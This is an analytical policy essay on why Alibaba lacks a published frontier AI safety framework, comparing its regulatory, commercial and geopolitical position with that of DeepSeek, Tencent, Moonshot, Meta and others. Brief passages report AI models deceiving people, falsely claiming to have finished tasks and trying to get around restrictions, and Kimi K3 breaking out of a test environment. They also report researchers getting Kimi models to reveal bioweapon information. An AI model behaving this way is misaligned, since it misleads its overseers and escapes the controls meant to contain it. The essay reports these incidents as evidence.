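Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Alibaba's competitor Tencent, has voiced the concern too. In November 2026 he said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", The Business Times reported. He may have brought the idea from OpenAI, where he used to work, but he was speaking as a senior scientist at one of China's largest technology companies. In January, at the same Beijing summit as Lin, he had argued that China needed more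 people willing to take very risky bets on new research. A researcher can want bolder research and still fear the harm it could do, so a speech calling for it is poor evidence that the speaker is indifferent to that harm.

### Whether culture explains anything on its own

Caution towards the government may explain much of what looks like culture. In 2020 Jack Ma publicly criticised China's regulatory system shortly before Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, was due to hold what would have been the largest share offering in history. The listing collapsed, and regulators then turned to other technology companies, fining the ride-hailing firm Didi $1.2 billion. According to Afra, Alibaba and other large companies stopped describing grand futures and emphasised compliance and stability instead. An executive who lived through this could be very worried about catastrophe and still not want to publish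 a document about how his company's next product might cause one.

This fear probably explains less now than it did in 2021. Wu has spoken openly about superintelligence since 2025, and Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" should make the general subject safer for companies to raise. Raising it about Qwen in particular remains riskier.

Alibaba may have started talking about AGI to appeal to investors. ChinaTalk's editor, who introduced Afra's column, thought Wu seemed sincere but gave more weight to investors, because Alibaba's shares had risen on its cloud growth and spending plans. A chief executive who attracts investors with a vision of superintelligence also has little reason to dwell on its dangers. But some American executives who raise money from similar investors talk about the dangers often, so this incentive is not a full explanation either.

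Companies can evidently publish a framework without sharing Anthropic's fears, which also weakens the cultural argument. Amazon, Cohere and Naver published theirs after promising to do so at the Seoul summit, and Cohere's is mostly about less extreme harms. Beliefs may well explain why Anthropic wrote the first framework and Alibaba did not, but they are a weaker explanation for why Alibaba still had none in 2026, when many companies with very different outlooks had published theirs.

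Comparing Alibaba with Anthropic makes it hard to isolate the effect of culture, because the two companies also operate under different laws and have different investors and histories with regulators. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that Alibaba's leadership is optimistic about advanced AI. Its chief executive has told developers for years that ever more capable AI is coming, and in the one speech available in full he treated coexistence with superintelligence as a reason for optimism. A company with such leadership might easily give low priority to a document about when to stop development.

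Alibaba has had reasons to reconsider. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that in controlled experiments, models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek deceived people, falsely claimed to have finished tasks and tried to get around restrictions. Outsiders do not know whether the people who decide on Qwen's releases share the concerns in the World Internet Conference report that Alibaba Cloud staff contributed to.

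## The explanation from business strategy and geopolitics

Executives who share those concerns could still decide that a framework would do Alibaba more harm than good. Alibaba gives models away to attract customers for its cloud, and a framework might require it to stop releasing them while its competitors continued. If Alibaba announced that Qwen had crossed a danger threshold, officials in Washington and Beijing would have a new reason to restrict it. A framework would gain Alibaba some trust, but many customers already use Qwen without one.

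There is good evidence that these incentives exist, but no public evidence that any of them influenced a decision about a framework, so any claim that they did is an inference.

### What Alibaba earns from free models

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) found that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Developers had built more than 113,000 other models on Qwen by mid-2025, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026).

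Alibaba earns nothing directly when people download Qwen. The company, China's leading cloud provider, hopes that people who try Qwen for free will later pay for computing power or access to larger models. According to Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026), chief executive Eddie Wu has argued that developers who run open Qwen models on their own machines also need the cloud once their product has real users. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think such choices may bring Alibaba's cloud business from across Southeast Asia.

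Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% to 61 billion yuan ($9.1 billion) in the quarter to September 2026, and AI products brought in 17.9 billion yuan. But Exame's *A Alibaba descobriu onde a IA dá dinheiro* (2026) notes that the accounts do not show each model's revenue. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many paying customers began with a free download, though Alibaba has clearly built its strategy on the idea that many do.

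### A biology threshold for an open-weight model

An if-then commitment assumes that the developer can do something about a dangerous model, but developers can do much less when the model is open-weight.

Suppose Alibaba set a threshold for biological weapons. If a Qwen model at least doubled the share of biology graduates who could write a workable plan for producing a known pathogen, the company would put safeguards in place before releasing it. Testers recruit two groups of graduates. One has a search engine, and 10% succeed. The other also has Qwen, and 30% succeed. The model has tripled the success rate, so Alibaba has to add the safeguards before release.

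| Safeguard | Customers use the model on Alibaba's servers | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | Alibaba screens every exchange | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Trained refusals | Users sometimes get round them | Users can also remove them by retraining |
| Account checks | Alibaba can limit sensitive functions to verified scientists | Users need no account |
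| Monitoring | Alibaba can notice a suspicious series of requests | Alibaba cannot see the requests |
| Repairs | Alibaba can update the model for everyone | Old copies remain in use |
| Withdrawal | Alibaba can switch the model off | Alibaba cannot recall the copies |

Most frameworks also require the developer to protect the weights against theft, which is pointless once the developer has published them. For this model, the action required by an if-then commitment would therefore be to withhold the weights.

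Alibaba could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, retrain the model and repeat the test. If only 12% of the second group succeeded, the model would be below the threshold and Alibaba could release it. This approach is promising, and Alibaba used it for Qwen4-Max to address cyberattacks. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness for open-weight models, "but it's not perfect", according to The Business Times.

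The second test would also have to be harder than the first. Some users will retrain the model on biology papers or connect it to specialised software, so the testers should try this too. They should leave a wide margin, because people will keep using the downloaded copies for years with tools that don't exist yet. A developer with a closed model can test again when a new tool appears and tighten its safeguards, but Alibaba would have to get the decision right before the release.

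Alibaba could still write a framework. It could adopt the rule "If a model crosses the threshold even after determined attempts to modify it, we will not release its weights," which is coherent and simpler than most of what Western developers have written. The difficulty is what Alibaba might lose by following it.

At first, a threshold that stopped Alibaba from releasing its flagship might matter little to the company. NVIDIA notes that a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max needs data-centre hardware, so few people could run it anyway, and Alibaba could still release smaller models. But small models improve quickly. In August 2026 *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported a score of 52 on Artificial Analysis' index for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a consumer machine. Qwen3.7-Max, until then Alibaba's closed flagship, had scored 47. The index measures general usefulness, and small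 models may gain knowledge of biology more slowly. If they gain it at a similar rate, though, a threshold that blocked one year's flagship could also block the next year's small models, which are the ones most developers can run.

A company that depends on open models has an obvious reason not to commit in advance to a safety framework that could restrict their release. The best argument for committing is that a dangerous ability would be hardest to contain in a small open model.

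### The follower's argument

A developer behind the leaders can argue that its models add little danger. On this view, Qwen should be judged by how much more harm people can do with it than without it. If a more capable model is already available, a malicious user would choose that one, so Alibaba's restraint would protect nobody.

Alibaba has had some grounds for saying this. Qwen4-Max ranked sixth on Code Arena, a leaderboard for real-world coding, according to Kiến Thức. In August, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gave Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58, against 60 for two other open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If Alibaba had withheld its weights that month, anyone who wanted a strong open model could have downloaded one of those instead.

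The argument is weaker when the leading models are closed. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* (Thorbecke, April 2026) put open models about six months behind proprietary ones. So an open model can be well behind the frontier and still be the first to give everyone unrestricted access to a dangerous ability. Criminals also do not seem to need the best model. In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, The Business Times reported.

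If every developer compares its model with what others have already released, each can add a little danger and call the addition negligible. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline, and Alibaba could do the same.

Being behind should also make a framework easier to adopt. A developer whose models are far from a threshold can promise to stop there without expecting to stop soon, though it must test the models to know how far away they are. Alibaba would also struggle to argue that it is behind while advertising that Qwen4-Max beats Claude Fable 5.1 at coding.

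### Testing in a release race

Testing takes time, and Alibaba has released models quickly. Around the beginning of April 2026 it launched three closed models within three days, according to Jordamøn. In the summer it previewed Qwen3.8-Max days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available. Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max on sale on 2 August and published the weights within a week. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A trial like the one with the biology graduates would probably take several weeks to organise and run. A company that waited for the result could lose its lead, and some developers who were about to choose a model could choose a competitor's.

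Chinese developers publish few safety results, which would fit this explanation, but would also fit if they tested thoroughly and kept the results private. The Business Times reports that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. Z.ai has no framework either, so this work evidently doesn't require one, but it shows that a race need not rule out checks before release.

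Cost is a poor reason for Alibaba not to publish a framework. Its capital spending rose 60% to 50.48 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) in the September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. A testing programme that cost $30 million a year, an invented but generous figure, would be about 0.1% of capital spending at that rate. Alibaba is under financial pressure. It spent 34.47 billion yuan more cash than it took in that quarter, and its shares were down about 40% for the year, so managers may resist anything that delays a product. But Alibaba already reviews its models internally, and writing down the rule for those reviews would cost very little.

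### American suspicion

On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that it had added Alibaba to a list of companies it regards as supporting the Chinese military. The department says Alibaba is affiliated with the body that supervises China's state-owned companies, and that it contributes to the defence industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba denies both claims and sued to have its name removed. According to AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the company says it has no relationship with the supervisory body and merely obeys the ministry's rules, as American companies in China also must.

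The Pentagon listing has few immediate legal effects. But it deters investors, and many people see it as a sign that harsher trade restrictions may follow, according to Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon’s blacklist*. Alibaba told the court it was already losing backers in the United States. Xiaomi and one Chinese chip-equipment maker got off the list after suing, but a judge ruled against the drone maker DJI.

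If Alibaba announced that Qwen had crossed a threshold for cyberattacks, even as a responsible warning, an American official could cite the announcement as proof that a company accused of helping the Chinese military had a powerful weapon. Alibaba's lawyers might well advise against publishing such a statement, or any document that committed the company to making one.

Promising to tell a government when a model becomes dangerous, as some Western developers do, could also cause trouble for Alibaba, because it would naturally report to a Chinese regulator. NDTV Profit's *Alibaba Sues The US, Seeking Removal From Pentagon's Blacklist* reports that the Pentagon already treats compliance with Chinese technology rules as a contribution to China's defence industry. The Pentagon might see a promise to tell the regulator about a new way of breaking into computer networks the same way.

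Further American restrictions could be expensive for Alibaba. On 19 November Wu told investors that new American export controls on computing power would affect the company's products and services in the coming year. He forecast cloud growth of 30% to 45% for the next financial year and said Alibaba might lower its 20-gigawatt target for data-centre capacity, according to *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01.

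All this gives Alibaba a motive for silence, but the reported grounds for the military listing concern the company's relations with Chinese state bodies, not Qwen's capabilities. A safety framework would neither prove nor disprove those relations. The listing also came too late to fully explain why Alibaba has no published framework. The department first posted a version of the list that included Alibaba in February 2026, and withdrew it within minutes. By then other developers had been publishing frameworks for more than two years.

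### Exposure in China

The Chinese commerce ministry's draft export rules create a similar problem at home. If Alibaba announced that Qwen had crossed a cyber threshold, it would be describing the kind of tool that the ministry wants to keep in China. Alibaba also has foreign sales to lose, since it offers Qwen4-Max through data centres in Singapore and Virginia, according to the price list in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

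Again the danger is plausible but recent, since the draft dates from October 2026. Alibaba has also been willing to take part of the risk by claiming that Qwen4-Max rivals the best American models. An official looking for "world-leading" models would find that claim more useful than a document about thresholds that Qwen might never reach.

A company that feared both governments would publish reassuring results and avoid saying which result would worry it. Alibaba's launch statement for Qwen4-Max fits this pattern, since it described safeguards and a favourable finding but gave no threshold. But Alibaba would have written the same statement as ordinary marketing, so it is weak evidence of geopolitical caution.

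### What a framework could earn

A framework might also bring in business. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Alibaba's marketing names the computer maker HP and the drug company AstraZeneca as clients. Large companies usually check their suppliers for risks, and a customer in medicine or finance could probably approve Qwen more easily if Alibaba had explained how it tests for dangerous abilities. Customers in Europe may also need assurance that regulators won't restrict the model.

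American suspicion strengthens this argument. Alibaba told the court that its business depends on the trust of its American partners. A framework wouldn't settle whether the company has military ties, but it would give those partners something to show their boards, especially if an outside organisation had checked the tests.

There is no good public evidence of how much customers value a safety framework. Qwen's popularity suggests that many developers don't ask for one. Thorbecke reported an estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80% use Chinese models. Start-ups care about price and performance, and can switch models if something goes wrong. A bank that builds Qwen into its systems for several years has more to lose, so a framework's value to Alibaba probably depends on how many such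 customers it wants abroad.

### Why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed

Alibaba is not known to have explained why it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. It gave no sizes, licence or date for the smaller open models it promised, according to TecAdmin. Safety, revenue and the draft export rules are possible reasons, and earlier releases help to distinguish between them.

| Model | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|
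| First Max model | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Before August 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, but limited to text |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed, with smaller open models promised |

Qwen3.8-Max was therefore the exception, and Alibaba returned to its usual practice with Qwen4-Max.

The safety explanation has some support. The launch followed months of alarm about AI systems that attacked real targets. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had also broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Asianet Newsable, relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, describes Qwen4-Max's cyber safeguards as an attempt to balance safety with releasing open models.

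But safety does not easily explain why Alibaba treated its last two flagships differently. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, for which it is not known to have filtered out offensive cyber data. Three months later it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, for which it had filtered out such data and described the protection against offensive use as significantly stronger. A safety rule could produce this result if Qwen4-Max were much more capable overall, or if Alibaba had become more cautious in the meantime. Alibaba has claimed neither, and it said its tests had found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities.

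Revenue explains the longer pattern better. In the spring Alibaba said it would continue to offer open models in "developer-friendly sizes", but it reserved the most capable versions for paying customers, according to Jordamøn. It also published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its Wan video models but kept 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 closed. Cyber risk is an unlikely reason for closing the video models, which can produce harmful fakes but don't help anyone break into computer networks. Alibaba also needs the money to reach its target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by its 2031 financial year.

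Even the open release of Qwen3.8-Max protected some of this revenue. The downloadable version could not process images or use the full million-token context window. Its licence required companies to negotiate separate terms if they earned more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model or coding assistants built on it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* presents the release as an answer to Kimi K3 and says other Chinese developers had taken the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed. Alibaba may have given up some sales to win that lead back.

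Revenue only partly explains why Alibaba reversed the decision after three months, and the draft export rules might explain the rest. If the ministry forbids the export after people abroad have downloaded the weights, Alibaba cannot take them back, but it can switch off foreign access to its own servers in a day. A cautious company could therefore keep selling Qwen4-Max in Virginia while it waited for the final rules. Meinhardt and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that a serious incident or a threat to national security could lead Beijing to restrict open models quickly.

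The draft export rules did not exist in 2025 and early 2026, so they cannot explain why Alibaba kept its flagships closed then. Most likely, Alibaba keeps its flagships closed to make money, competition led it to make an exception in August, and the draft rules discouraged it from making another in November. Safety may have contributed, but there is less evidence for it. This explanation would look weaker if Moonshot and Tencent, which faced the same draft rules, published the full weights of their autumn flagships. Revenue will look like the main reason for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights if Alibaba releases them once a successor is on sale, whereas a release soon after the ministry drops or narrows the ban would point to the export rules.

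Alibaba's closed releases undermine the argument that open weights explain the missing framework. Alibaba has kept every Max model except one on its own servers, where it can filter requests, check accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. It could have written a framework for the Max line alone without losing any downloads of its smaller models.

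## Testing the explanations against other developers

Alibaba could have written a framework for its closed models. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which is also based in Hangzhou, published one for open models that sets out when it will release or withhold a model's weights. Until then no Chinese company was known to have a frontier safety framework, so anything Chinese companies have in common could have explained why Alibaba had none.

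Alibaba has not given its reasons, so the best available way to test the explanations is to compare it with several developers that share only some of its circumstances, including DeepSeek.

### What each explanation predicts

If Chinese regulation replaces a company framework, or makes one too risky to publish, then no company regulated by the Cyberspace Administration of China should have published one, whether its models are open or closed. If companies publish because of foreign law, frameworks should come from developers that sell powerful models in Europe or the United States, and some developers covered by European law should publish only a summary.

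The explanation based on beliefs has two versions. If national culture matters most, Chinese developers as a group should lack frameworks. If the views of a company's leaders matter most, a company whose leaders dismiss frontier AI risks should lack a framework even in Europe, and a company whose leaders worry about them could have one in China.

If open weights are the obstacle, we would expect developers with closed models to publish frameworks and those that release the weights of their best models not to. If the obstacle is fear of both the US and Chinese governments, we would expect none of the large Chinese developers to publish one.

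Companies may also publish frameworks simply because they promised to. All twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list had signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba never did. However, Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks before they signed.

In the table, the Seoul column follows the list of twenty signatories as of December 2025.

| Developer | Home | Flagship | Seoul signatory | Published framework |
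|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Closed (Qwen4-Max, November 2026) | No | None by June 2026, none known since |
| DeepSeek | China | Open (V4 series, 2026) | No | Yes, as a summary (December 2026) |
| Tencent | China | Weights promised (Hy4, November 2026) | No | Not on METR's list (December 2025); safety report promised (November 2026) |
| Moonshot | China | Weights promised (Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026) | No | Not on METR's list (December 2025); a stated aim on cyber ability (October 2026) |
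| Z.ai | China | Open (GLM-5.3, August 2026) | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | No commercial flagship | No | Yes (July 2025), since revised as 2.0 |
| Mistral | France | Open (Mistral Large 3, December 2025) | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Naver | South Korea | Closed (HyperCLOVA X, 2023) | Yes | Yes (by December 2025), without capability thresholds |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Open (Jais, 2023) | Yes | Yes (by December 2025) |
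| Meta | United States | Open (Llama 4, April 2025) | Yes | Yes (version 1.1 in July 2025, version 2 in April 2026) |

Whether a developer releases open models is a poor predictor of whether it has published a framework. DeepSeek, G42 and Meta have open models and published frameworks, Mistral and Z.ai have open models but no framework, and Alibaba has a closed flagship and no framework.

Nationality did better until December. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had no framework by METR's count at the end of 2025, and the eight included all three Chinese signatories. If nationality made no difference, the chance of this would be:

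(8/20) × (7/19) × (6/18) ≈ 0.05

So being Chinese, or something associated with it, probably mattered in 2025. The three Chinese signatories were all young companies with far less money than Google or Microsoft. Mistral and Inflection AI were too, and they had no framework either.

### Red and yellow lines from a Shanghai laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, released the first Chinese framework, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, with the research group Concordia AI in July 2025. They have since revised it to version 2.0.

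Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of line in the first version, which divide models into three tiers of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add protective measures and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on developing the model further or releasing it to the public.

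The red lines cover cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. One of the biological lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". That wording is broad enough that a good textbook might cross it, so the framework pairs the line with tests such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Multiple-choice tests measure what a model knows, which is easier to measure than how much it would help a person in a laboratory, but less informative. Under the framework, a developer would predict a model's abilities before training it, test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards.

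A Chinese state-backed institution published a framework with red lines for catastrophic risks sixteen months before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, and no official is publicly known to have objected. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese regulation or culture rules out public thresholds.

The laboratory's framework is weaker evidence against the business explanation, because it shows that a framework is possible in China but not that a company would want one. The laboratory is a nonprofit with no shareholders or cloud service, so it loses little by holding a model back, whereas Alibaba would be limiting products it needs to sell. The laboratory also meant its framework as an example for other developers to adopt.

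### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek is a company, and a competitor of Alibaba's. The fullest account of its policy comes from 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each new model with other developers' models and assigns it to one of three tiers:

- L1: The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release it, including its weights, once it has passed the applicable safety evaluations.
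- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model, but not the best models available only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse the model against its red lines, apply strict safeguards and obtain approval.
- L3: The model matches or beats those as well. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

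According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek gives a model a separate tier for each risk area, so the same model could be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. If DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it tests the model without the filters that protect its own service, because people who download the model will not have them. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported that DeepSeek also considers releasing the weights of L2 models in stages. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. Its members come from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts.

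The tiers are capability thresholds, because reaching one triggers specified safeguards, but they are defined relative to other models. If the best open-weight model scores 70 on a test of cyberattack ability and the best closed model scores 85, a DeepSeek model that scores 75 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 80, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, even though it is no safer than before. L1 turns the follower's argument into a rule by treating a model as less worrying when people can already download a stronger one.

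The red lines could limit this drift, but press accounts do not give their levels and describe the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. 刘 also cautions that it is not yet clear how strictly companies will follow their own commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Still, DeepSeek has told outsiders what kind of finding would make it withhold a model's weights and who would decide, while Alibaba has disclosed neither.

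DeepSeek says its purpose is to manage the risks of open weights while keeping their benefits. It may also have had European law in mind. The term "systemic risk" appears in both the document's title and the EU AI Act, and DeepSeek's four risk areas nearly match those in the European Code of Practice. DeepSeek published a summary of its policy, which the code calls for.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside review, had appeared a week earlier, on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed on the fee in advance. If DeepSeek was among the Chinese companies that the European Commission questioned in August, the review and the policy would be good answers to the Commission's questions. This is an inference from wording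 and dates, and DeepSeek is not known to have confirmed it.

DeepSeek's policy also fits October's draft Chinese export rules for "world-leading" models, since the policy's strictest tier is for models that match the global frontier. The company may therefore have been preparing for both EU and Chinese rules.

Either way, DeepSeek's policy badly weakens the claim that Chinese regulation prevents Alibaba from publishing a framework. DeepSeek published it under the same regulator as Alibaba, five months after the Future of Life Institute had attributed both companies' low ratings largely to Chinese regulation. The local rules are also alike, because both companies are based in Zhejiang province, where the AI regulations that Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted in 2022 don't apply.

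The regulatory explanation could still hold if the state's signals changed in 2026 and DeepSeek reacted first. But Alibaba received the same signals. If it publishes something similar within a few months, it will seem to have been slow rather than unwilling.

DeepSeek's policy also weakens the open-weights explanation. DeepSeek releases the weights of its flagship models, while Alibaba usually keeps its own closed, so a policy could restrict more of DeepSeek's usual releases. DeepSeek's relative tiers make its policy less restrictive, because it can keep releasing a model that trails the best open ones. Alibaba could have adopted similar tiers. On 4 December, the day it reported on DeepSeek's policy, TechNode also reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. A model of that size might well fall into DeepSeek's lowest tier.

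American suspicion did not stop DeepSeek from publishing a policy either. Reports of hackers using its model gave the company an obvious reason to avoid drawing more attention to cyber risk, but it may have concluded that a policy would help its reputation more than silence would.

### What Tencent, Moonshot and Z.ai have published

The other large Chinese developers look more like Alibaba. They described safeguards in autumn 2026, and Moonshot came close to stating a threshold.

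Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista reported in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. The company also found in tests that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

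Alibaba's statement about Qwen4-Max twelve days later had nearly the same contents, and neither company said what result would have changed its decision. Tencent did promise to publish a report on its safety tests when it releases the model's weights. Mint credits Tencent with an "AI-safety framework" covering data, algorithms and operations, but it describes Alibaba's governance principles in similar language, and those principles contain no thresholds.

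Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Unlike Alibaba and Tencent, Moonshot published figures for the effect. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards. Nobody has independently verified these results. If they are right, the filtering lowered the score by about a tenth, which suggests that Qwen4-Max and Hy4 may also have kept much of their offensive ability.

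Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This resembles a threshold, but it is an aim rather than a commitment, and Moonshot did not explain how it measures the frontier or who decides. K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Moonshot could therefore have raised the offensive ability available in open models and still met its aim, as long as some closed model remained ahead. Under DeepSeek's policy, such a model might need a committee's approval.

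The stated aim also leaves out biology. In September, Mint reported that Moonshot was conducting a review after researchers got its Kimi models to reveal how to produce biological weapons. A framework would have committed Moonshot to test for this in advance.

Z.ai promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, and two years later it still had not. This weakens the idea that Alibaba would have published one if it had signed there. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents and with measures against threats from models used internally, so the company already has some of the practices a framework would describe. Z.ai's failure to publish fits the regulatory and business explanations equally well, since it faces Chinese regulators and competes through open models.

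Unfamiliarity with frameworks is a poor explanation for any of these companies. The World Internet Conference's November report, which recommends setting thresholds in advance, lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the Chinese developer MiniMax. DeepSeek, the company that published thresholds a few weeks later, is not on the list. However, staff who contribute to such a report may have no say over their company's releases.

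DeepSeek's history also shows that outsiders can conclude little from missing documents. Zhang and colleagues noted that the company had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber ability without disclosing the evaluations.

### Developers outside China

Mistral, a French company, had no published framework in June 2026, and neither Chinese regulators nor Chinese culture can explain that. It had promised one at Seoul and had signed the European Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute gave it the lowest overall score of the nine companies in its index, three of which are Chinese.

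The institute also criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying, and at times dismissing, frontier risk. This supports the version of the belief explanation that concerns a company's leaders. Eddie Wu's optimism about superintelligence differs from dismissing the danger, but either attitude could make a framework a low priority. Mistral also releases open models, so it fits the business explanation too.

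Naver and G42 weaken a different cultural claim, that frameworks are a Western practice. Naver is South Korean and G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, and both had published frameworks by December 2025. G42's is fairly demanding as written. In the excerpts that METR collected, a model reaches one of G42's biological thresholds if it enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse, including biochemical weapons, but has no capability thresholds.

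Both companies had promised a framework at Seoul, and neither makes models that rank as close to the frontier as Qwen. A threshold is a small burden for a developer that does not expect to reach it soon. It would be a larger burden for Alibaba, so the two cases are better evidence about culture than about business incentives. The United Arab Emirates is also a reason not to generalise by country, because its Technology Innovation Institute signed at Seoul too but had published nothing by METR's count.

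Meta is the clearest evidence that a developer can combine a framework with open weights. It had a framework while it was releasing Llama's weights, and version 1.1 dates from July 2025, two months before California's governor signed the law that now requires one. METR quotes a commitment in that framework to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, though Meta has since weakened its pledges to pause.

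Version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026, addresses open weights directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta plans its assessment around how it intends to deploy a model, including whether it will release the model openly. Safeguards on a model that people use through Meta's servers have to withstand attackers who use the best available prompting techniques, while those on an open-weight model have to withstand people who change its behaviour through further training. A model could therefore be acceptable to offer through Meta's servers but not to release openly.

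Alibaba could apply the same distinction to its closed Max models and its smaller open ones. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it would lose less by withholding a model than might a company that uses free models to attract cloud customers. Meta's case shows that a framework for open models is workable, but not whether Alibaba would find one worthwhile.

### The cyber limits of autumn 2026

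Moonshot announced cyber limits on 24 October, Tencent on 4 November and Alibaba on 16 November. The Commerce Ministry had proposed its export ban about a week before Moonshot's announcement. Three competitors are unlikely to have made such similar announcements within 24 days by coincidence.

The dates are less convincing than they first appear. Moonshot could hardly have filtered the training data for a model in the three-trillion-parameter class and tested the result against a comparable version without the safeguards in a week. It either knew about the proposal well before the public did or started the work for another reason.

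The limits only partly match the draft. According to The Indian Express, the ministry proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. Tencent and Alibaba removed offensive cyber material but deliberately kept their models' ability to find vulnerabilities, which the draft might also restrict. Both also worked on biological risks, which the draft, as reported, does not mention. A company that had designed its safeguards around the draft would probably have chosen differently on both points.

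Recent incidents are another likely cause. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had broken out of a British test environment. In October Tencent disclosed that AI agents it used to test other developers' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service, Amap. Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised stronger controls. These events, and the American attacks of the summer, gave all three companies a reason to reassure the public before the ministry published anything. After Moonshot announced its limits, Tencent and Alibaba also risked looking careless if they said nothing.

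The draft could still have affected the timing and wording of the announcements, or led companies to finish work they had already begun. It could also explain why Moonshot and Tencent felt able to promise open weights, since a model with weaker offensive abilities should be easier to export. But all three companies faced the same proposal, so those promises are evidence against the idea that the draft alone made Alibaba keep Qwen4-Max closed.

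Whether the pressure came from the ministry or from the incidents, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba responded by changing their models and announcing the changes. An export rule gives a company a reason to make its model less dangerous, but not to publish the level of danger at which it would stop. State pressure can therefore explain the cyber filter in Qwen4-Max much better than it can explain the absence of thresholds.

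### The limits of the comparison

Ten developers are too few to separate this many causes, especially since the causes tend to occur together. Chinese companies share a regulator, a political culture and exposure to American restrictions, and most of the leading ones release open models. When Z.ai and Alibaba both lack a framework, any of these could be the reason.

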